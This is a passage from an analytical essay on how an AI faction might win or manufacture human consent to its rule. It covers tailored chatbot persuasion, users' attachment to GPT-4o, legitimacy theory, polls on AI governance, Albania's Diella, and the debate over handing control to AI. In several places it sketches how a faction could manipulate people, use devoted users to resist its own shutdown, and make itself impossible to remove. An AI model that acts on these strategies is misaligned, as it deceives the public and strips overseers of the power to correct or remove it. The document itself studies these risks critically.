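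Radio sends every listener the same message, a weakness an AI system could avoid. The Nazis' radio speeches put off some listeners who did not hate Jews. A chatbot could praise a ruler's firmness to one resident and talk about new clinics to the next. Tailoring messages this way might do more to prevent a backlash than to make the average message more persuasive, although people who compared their conversations could discover the tailoring.

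### People who did not want to lose GPT-4o

Emotional dependence is harder to study in a short experiment, but OpenAI provided an unplanned test. In August 2025 it introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's standard model for more than a year. Users protested online under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from those first days. About 27 per cent expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13 per cent described relying on it for things like creative work. Many users were angry that OpenAI had not given them a choice. One student complained that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". However, the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people often write more dramatically in public than they feel.

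In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT after all. The protesters were better organised this time. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of a "calculated breach of trust". Some protesters threatened to cancel their subscriptions and wrote to investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026) reported that others tried to build their own copies.

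OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 13 February anyway, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on any given day (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). That figure understates the model's popularity, because most users did not pay and so could not choose it. Even 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users is a great many people, but they could not do OpenAI enough damage to make it keep the model.

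A faction could find even a few such people useful. They defended a model against the company that owned it, and there is no sign that the model organised them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who regarded this as a safety problem, because a model that is good at emotional rapport can lead people to oppose its withdrawal. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee had publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. If a faction's developers decided to shut it down, a handful of devoted users in the right jobs might help it more than thousands of petitioners.

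Attachment has drawbacks for a ruler too. These users were loyal to GPT-4o, not to OpenAI, and many came to resent the company because they loved its product. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that people also complained about changes in the model's behaviour while it was still available. A faction that changed a popular companion to make it more obedient could lose some of the loyalty it had built.

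### Could AI remake most people's opinions?

Amodei thinks much more powerful AI systems that were part of people's daily lives and influenced them for months or years could probably brainwash many people, perhaps most, into any ideology a ruler wanted. The experiments so far don't show whether he is right, because they tested a few short conversations with strangers. The answer depends largely on whether the effects of many conversations add up.

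Suppose each conversation moves someone 10 points towards the ruler, and 40 per cent of any shift survives a month later, roughly as in the Science experiments. With one conversation a month, the person would be 10 points closer after the first, 14 after the second, and never more than about 17. With one a week, the total would approach 49 points. But this assumes that the tenth conversation persuades as well as the first, which is doubtful because people may have heard the best arguments by then or be tired of the subject.

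Sceptics can also point out that most people would rather not have these conversations. The researchers paid participants in the experiments, and Hackenburg and colleagues think it may be hard to get people to sustain long political discussions outside a survey. Vargiu and Nai say that people in ordinary life hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them. They also note that election advertising probably changes fewer than one vote in a hundred, despite all the money parties spend on it.

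A faction might get around the lack of interest by influencing people during conversations they wanted to have anyway. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist who studies persuasion, gave Science News the example of someone who asks a chatbot about dinner and hears that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. One such remark would presumably have little effect. But a system that helped people with work, their children's homework and medical worries would have thousands of opportunities to influence them, and would only need to persuade them that it was on their side.

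The objection that competing messages would limit manipulation is stronger while rival factions can still be heard. If two equally persuasive factions argued opposite sides, much of their influence might cancel out, and people might learn something from the argument. A faction that controlled the main channels would not face that opposition there. German radio helped whichever side ran it, so keeping opponents off the air may be worth more to a ruler than having better arguments. The ruler would still have to control private conversation, because people talk to their neighbours.

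Distrust may give people only limited protection. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in earlier research, labelling a message as AI-generated did not reduce its effect. But *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites evidence that people, though they rarely detect a chatbot's manipulative remarks, comply less when warned at the right moment. The warning would have to come from a source the faction did not control.

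Brainwashing most of the population therefore seems possible for a faction that had years, a near-monopoly on information and a place in everyone's daily life, but nobody has shown anything close to it. A faction with those advantages would already be very powerful. Early on, when it needed people most, it would more likely have to make do with shifting opinion by a few points, winning over a minority of enthusiasts and deceiving particular people. That could still be enough to win a close vote or get a few engineers to help.

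### Whether manufactured agreement is consent

The political theorist Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that shaping what people want is a form of power over them. He distinguished three dimensions of power. The first is winning an open dispute, as when a council outvotes residents who object to a factory. The second is keeping the dispute off the agenda, so the council never votes. The third is influencing residents' beliefs and desires so they never think of objecting.

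One of his examples came from the political scientist Matthew Crenson, who compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago began to regulate air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to Gary's dependence on a single company, U.S. Steel, which hardly had to say anything about pollution. People in Gary presumably did not want to breathe dirty air, yet for years few of them raised the issue.

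A well-known difficulty with Lukes's idea is that an outsider who says contented people have been manipulated needs some way of knowing what they would otherwise have wanted. Lukes suggested looking at what people do when the power over them relaxes. This might work for a company town after the company leaves, but a faction might never relax its influence. The anthropologist James C. Scott objected that people at the bottom often see through their rulers' claims and only pretend to accept them, much like Kuran's teacher with the portrait on her wall.

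Another way to judge an opinion is to ask how someone came to hold it. The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that when people accept a justification for someone's power, their acceptance does not support the justification if that same power produced the acceptance. The town's belief in the forged report fails this test. So does the belief of the subjects of Hume's usurper that he is their lawful prince, which they come to hold because he has ruled them for so long.

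Almost every government might fail a strict version of the test, since states run schools and most of them teach children to respect the state. Under a less demanding version, people consent if they would still agree after learning how they came to their opinion and what the ruler had kept from them. Residents who voted for fewer blackouts would probably pass. Those who never heard about the next town's grid would pass only if they would have voted yes even knowing about it. The widower is a harder case, because he may know why he is voting yes and not mind. Whether he consents then depends mostly on how well he could bear losing the chatbot.

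All these people consent in the literal sense, but consent normally matters morally because it gives people some control over what others do to them. A patient who signs a consent form after the surgeon lied about the operation has not really allowed it. If a faction decides in advance what people will answer, asking them gives them no control.

The same problem affects legitimacy. Argyle points out in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democratic governments depend on persuasion for their authority, and that ideally people weigh reliable evidence for several views before changing their minds. Manipulated people might believe in a faction's right to rule as firmly as people persuaded by evidence, but their belief would not give the faction a moral right to rule.

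The difference between producing consent and earning it may not matter to the ruler in practice. When force is expensive, a ruler has a financial reason to win taxpayers over with better courts and roads. That reason would disappear if a few conversations with a chatbot had the same effect for a tiny fraction of the cost. Manipulation could also get people to do the work that is hardest to extract by force. An electrician who sincerely believed in the faction would tell it everything she knew about the substation, whether or not her belief was justified.

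However, manufactured agreement may be less durable than earned support. Someone who supports a ruler because the courts are fair can learn how it operates and still support it. But if many people support it because they believed the same forged report, they may all turn against it on the day the truth comes out. They would also have little reason to feel bound by what they had agreed to. This gives a faction a reason to prefer honest persuasion where it works nearly as well, but only while it needs people and they might discover the deception.

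## Would people accept an AI ruler?

A faction that chose honest persuasion would have to give people a reason to think it had a right to rule. It could not appeal to tradition, because a new ruler has none. It could point to its exceptional abilities or to a law that put it in charge. It could also leave a human president in office and issue its orders through him, much as the British kept a nawab in the Carnatic after taking over his government.

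### Results, procedures and laws

Suppose an AI system takes over a country's hospitals and waiting times halve. Patients would have good reason to want it to stay, but running the hospitals well would not give it a right to run them. Similarly, a surgeon may know far better than her patient whether to operate, but she still needs his consent. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that expertise gives someone a right to rule.

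Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies Estlund's point to superintelligent systems and adds that people might not be able to tell how well such a system was doing. The system might change so much about the country's health that nobody could say what would have happened without it. It could also predict which figures people would judge it by, and improve those. Checking whether waiting times were still a good measure might take abilities only the system had.

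This is a strong objection to the system's moral right to rule, but it may have little effect on what people believe. A patient whose wait for a hip replacement falls from a year to a month will probably be impressed anyway.

People also want reasons, especially for decisions that go against them. Rost distinguishes reasoning that someone has hidden from reasoning that no human could follow. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, although its developer kept its workings secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits, and judges still had to decide the sentence themselves. The developer chose this secrecy, and a law could end it. But even if a superhuman system published everything, people might not be able to understand why it had closed their hospital.

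In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) writes that people may not need a full explanation of every decision. But good performance does not guarantee that they will accept a system's authority. Social media gave far more people a way to publish their views, but many still asked why a few firms should decide what everyone else could say. Abiri recommends that institutions people already recognise write an AI system's rules, and that people get reasons in plain language and be able to appeal to someone impartial. For example, if the system refused a farmer a water permit, it would send her a letter naming the rule it had applied, and she could take the letter to a court.

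A superhuman faction could write excellent letters, and many more than any ministry could. Tyler's interviews in Chicago suggest that people would think better of a ruler who treated them this way. Allowing appeals would be a bigger concession, since an impartial court would sometimes overrule the faction. Even good procedures might not be enough. Abiri argues that court-like bodies such as Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, can justify how a company uses its power but not the fact that it has that power.

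A law might supply that justification. Parliaments already leave interest rates to unelected central bankers and could appoint an AI system in a similar way. But *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out that legal standards for delegating power, giving reasons and reviewing decisions are still written for human officials. A legislature would have to rewrite those standards or keep a person to sign the decisions.

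It would also have to settle whose values the system should follow. Steingrüber and Baum note in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) that reasonable people disagree about values and nobody can prove one answer correct. Experts therefore can't justify imposing their own values by showing that those values are correct. Giving everyone affected a say might justify the choice instead, but Steingrüber and Baum doubt this would be enough on its own and suggest combining it with expert judgement and safeguards against a monopoly over AI. A superhuman faction could not honestly claim this kind of mandate, since people did not choose its aims, though it could still let them vote on particular policies, such as the tax rate.

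A human figurehead would avoid most of these questions. Officials could keep obeying the presidency, which they already accept, without having to decide what they thought of AI. This would work as long as the president read out what the faction gave him and people did not know, or did not mind, who had written it.

### Human and algorithmic decisions compared

In experiments, people have objected much more to a machine deciding alone than to a machine and a person deciding together. In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Starke and Lünich had 572 people judge decisions by EU politicians, by an AI system, or by both together. Participants tended to see the AI system on its own as illegitimate in every respect. They rated the process and results of joint decisions about as highly as those of politicians alone, but thought politicians alone gave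 citizens more of a say.

Acceptance also depends on the type of decision. In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (Lee, 2018), people thought an algorithm was as fair as a human manager at scheduling shifts, but less fair at hiring staff or judging their work. An AI ruler might therefore meet less resistance if it began by setting train timetables rather than prison sentences.

People may also lose trust in an AI ruler after seeing it make a mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched a forecasting model make errors were less willing to rely on it, even if they had also watched it beat a human forecaster. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and that the size of the adjustment they were allowed hardly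 mattered to them. If this holds in politics, an AI ruler could gain a good deal of acceptance while giving up very little control.

Politics may well be different, because a student who distrusts a forecast risks a few dollars, while a citizen may be deciding who can send her to prison. These experiments also took place before most people had used a capable chatbot.

### What people tell pollsters

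The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* covers seven rounds of online surveys with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It reports that 58 per cent trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and that 37 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than those representatives. (The Project's *Democracy and AI* gives 58 per cent for the question about better decisions, perhaps because of different wording or a mix-up.) Fifty-five per cent trusted the chatbots, but only about 34 per cent trusted AI companies.

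Believing that AI would decide better is different from wanting it to decide. In a later round, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would like their communities to make decisions. Only 3.7 per cent wanted an AI to decide for them, and 8.4 per cent wanted another person to. About half chose an AI that would help them understand the issues while they decided for themselves. 65.8 per cent said AI should never set the rules everyone lives under, even if it were more accurate than people. Yet 36.6 per cent thought it could make better decisions than their representatives. Many people apparently distinguish between an expert and a boss, as Estlund does.

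The project warns that this round was not a representative poll. It recruited people online, and two thirds of them were under 35. But polls of Americans have found similar reluctance. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions, 23 per cent answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount" and 64 per cent answered "not much" or "not at all". *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a November 2026 Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 people, in which 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.

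Proof that AI gets better results might not change this much. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans who should read their medical scans if AI were proven more accurate than people. Only 3 per cent would rely on AI alone, while 81 per cent wanted both AI and a human.

*(POLL) 41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power* (2025) reports that 41 per cent of American voters under 40, when asked directly, supported replacing lawmakers with an AI system that would control most public policy, and 49 per cent opposed it. More than a third would also let an advanced system determine people's rights, including rights to speech and property. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the poll was by Rasmussen and Heartland, a free-market think tank that campaigns on such issues. Young Americans may have changed their minds since then, because Gallup (2026) found that they had become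 more sceptical of AI on several measures. Even before chatbots were common, a quarter of Europeans said they would prefer AI to politicians for policy decisions, according to a 2019 survey described in the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019).

The wording probably explains part of the gap between 41 per cent and 3.7 per cent, though the two surveys also asked different people. Someone fed up with Congress may prefer AI if those are the only two choices, but prefer to decide for herself if she can.

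### Why the answers may not predict obedience

You risk nothing by telling a pollster that you would refuse an AI's orders, but you might lose your job if you actually refused. An AI ruler that 59 per cent of people rejected could still get nearly all of them to pay their taxes, as unpopular human rulers do.

People may also never face the question as pollsters ask it. In the survey of 69 countries, a third of participants preferred to have an AI apply existing rules quickly rather than sit through a longer meeting. People could accept this for parking permits, then for planning disputes, and eventually accept an AI government without having voted for one.

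Some people have obeyed machines they had good reason to doubt. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot instead of leaving by the door they had come in through, although half had just seen it lose its way. In a smaller follow-up, most did not leave by that door even when the robot pointed them towards a dark room with no visible exit.

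A person may still have more authority than a machine. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier and colleagues had either a human or a small robot tell people to rename computer files, a very dull task, and urge them to continue when they wanted to stop. About 86 per cent obeyed the human to the end, but only 46 per cent obeyed the robot. Participants in both experiments knew they were in a university study and may have assumed that nothing bad could happen.

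Surveys could also overstate people's willingness to obey. A voter who likes the idea of an incorruptible AI ruler may change his mind when it closes his local hospital. People in the forecasting experiments similarly gave up on a model after seeing it make mistakes.

### Albania's AI "minister"

Albania's government introduced Diella in January 2025 as a virtual assistant that helped people get documents from a state website. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister that would take over decisions about public contracts and free them of corruption. Diella, shown as a woman in traditional Albanian dress, addressed parliament by video while opposition members protested.

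Legally, Diella was hardly a minister. Albania's constitution lets anyone eligible for parliament become a minister, and only adult citizens are eligible. The president's decree got around this by making Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Rama spoke of handing contract decisions to Diella step by step, but the decree did not give software the power to award contracts.

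Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional. Some Albanians hoped that software would be harder to bribe than officials, while others joked that even Diella would become corrupt. The sceptics had reason for doubt, because whoever controls the software can control what it recommends. By December 2025, prosecutors were investigating whether senior staff at the state agency that developed Diella had rigged tenders.

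The case is weak evidence about whether people would obey an AI, because Diella gave no orders. It also reverses the usual figurehead arrangement, since the AI had the title while a human politician kept the power and the legal responsibility.

### Towns that refused data centres

People have withheld consent more effectively from data centres than from AI itself. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community and 77 per cent worried that data centres would raise electricity costs.

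On 3 November 2026, ten American states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution, so the results are weak evidence of what they thought of AI as a ruler.

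These votes can keep new data centres out of particular towns or make them harder to build. They do not shut down AI systems already running elsewhere, and a company that loses in one county can look for land in another. State legislatures can also often override local rules. Galtung's condition helps explain why the votes still matter. AI companies need land and electricity, so if enough places refused at once, they could slow the companies down considerably.

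A vote can stop a construction project only if the builder obeys the law or somebody enforces it. Courts can reach an AI company through its shareholders, bank accounts and employees. They might not be able to reach a superhuman faction with its own machines and guards.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

AI companies argued openly in November 2026 about whether people should give up some of this control. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that, according to unnamed sources, a consensus had developed among some Anthropic employees that people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe. They argued that if AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide may be irrational or even unethical, just as it would make sense to drive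 much less once self-driving cars were clearly safer.

Mills also quoted Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying earlier that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also suggested in an essay that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they judged worth rewarding in people. He had presented this as one possible economy, perhaps based on human values. Elsewhere, he had said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trained its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

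Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. According to Castro, Amodei thought that even if a central authority could make decisions more efficiently, this would not justify giving up self-determination. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views about letting it do tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

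He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report.

Both accounts could be largely true, since Anthropic's employees can hold views that its chief executive rejects. Mills did not say how many employees held this view. Castro notes that Amodei pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he had favoured democratic oversight. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) says that he did not address his previous remarks, presumably those Axios had quoted. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers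 can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing. Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing can explain his remark about safety-critical cases, because a system that brakes a car does not govern anyone. The distinction fits less easily with his description of a system that distributes a society's resources, though describing such an economy does not mean recommending it. Amodei and his rivals all sell AI, so each had a commercial reason to reassure the public.

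Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, thinks many people in the industry accept a future in which AI runs companies and governments. In a lecture published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026) and covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said they accept it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball, who stressed that the views were his own, rejects this future and thinks its adherents have overestimated how fast AI will displace people. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an AI developer who did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI but could see no other option once superintelligence arrived.

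An AI faction could benefit from this kind of resignation without earning anyone's approval. The officers Singh interviewed had joined the side they expected to win. Similarly, people who think AI rule is inevitable may decide that resisting it is pointless, and if enough of them do, their expectation could help bring it about.

### Delegation that people can take back

Giving AI a task can be harder to undo than letting it govern. A city council that lets AI set bus fares has handed over a small piece of government, but it can take the decision back next week. If people let AI design the next AI system and the new system resists correction, they may never be able to undo that choice. Amodei says that this kind of design work may need limits.

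Rost describes the most favourable version of AI authority as one with a limited scope, human institutions that can suspend or replace the system, and regular votes on whether to keep it. Ancient Rome had a similar arrangement for emergencies. The Senate could have a dictator appointed for at most six months. Cincinnatus is said to have won his war and resigned sixteen days after his appointment in 458 BC. Rost points out that such a dictator lived among people who expected him to leave and could punish him if he did not. Four centuries later, Julius Caesar became dictator for life, and his opponents assassinated him to end his rule.

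People could remove an AI ruler only if it chose not to resist or if they had built it so that it could not. Rost notes that the first option requires the system to share our wish for it to accept correction, which is the alignment problem again. Nobody has shown how to build a superhuman system that cannot resist removal.

People would also have to notice that something was wrong. Legislators who can't follow a central bank's reasoning can still look at inflation, question the governor and appoint a new one. Rost argues that with a superhuman system, all these checks could fail together, because each depends on people's ability to judge the system's work for themselves.

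Even a perfectly obedient AI could become impossible to remove. Suppose a town lets AI run its power grid for five years and then votes on whether to continue. By then, the town's engineers have retired and nobody has trained new ones. The residents can vote no, but the lights may go out if they do, so a vote to continue would be weak evidence that they consented. To preserve the choice, the town would have to keep paying engineers and have them run the grid themselves for a few weeks each year, which would look like a waste of money as long as the AI worked well.

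A society could lose the ability to take decisions back from AI without agreeing to give it up. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose greatest fear is that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. A parliament in that position could still pass a law dismissing its AI advisers, but it might need those advisers to predict the law's effects.

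Some people might knowingly vote for an AI ruler they could never remove, perhaps because they trusted it more than any future politician. They would have consented, but their children would not have. Hume made the same objection to the idea that an ancient contract could justify the governments of his day, because that idea assumed fathers could bind their most distant descendants.
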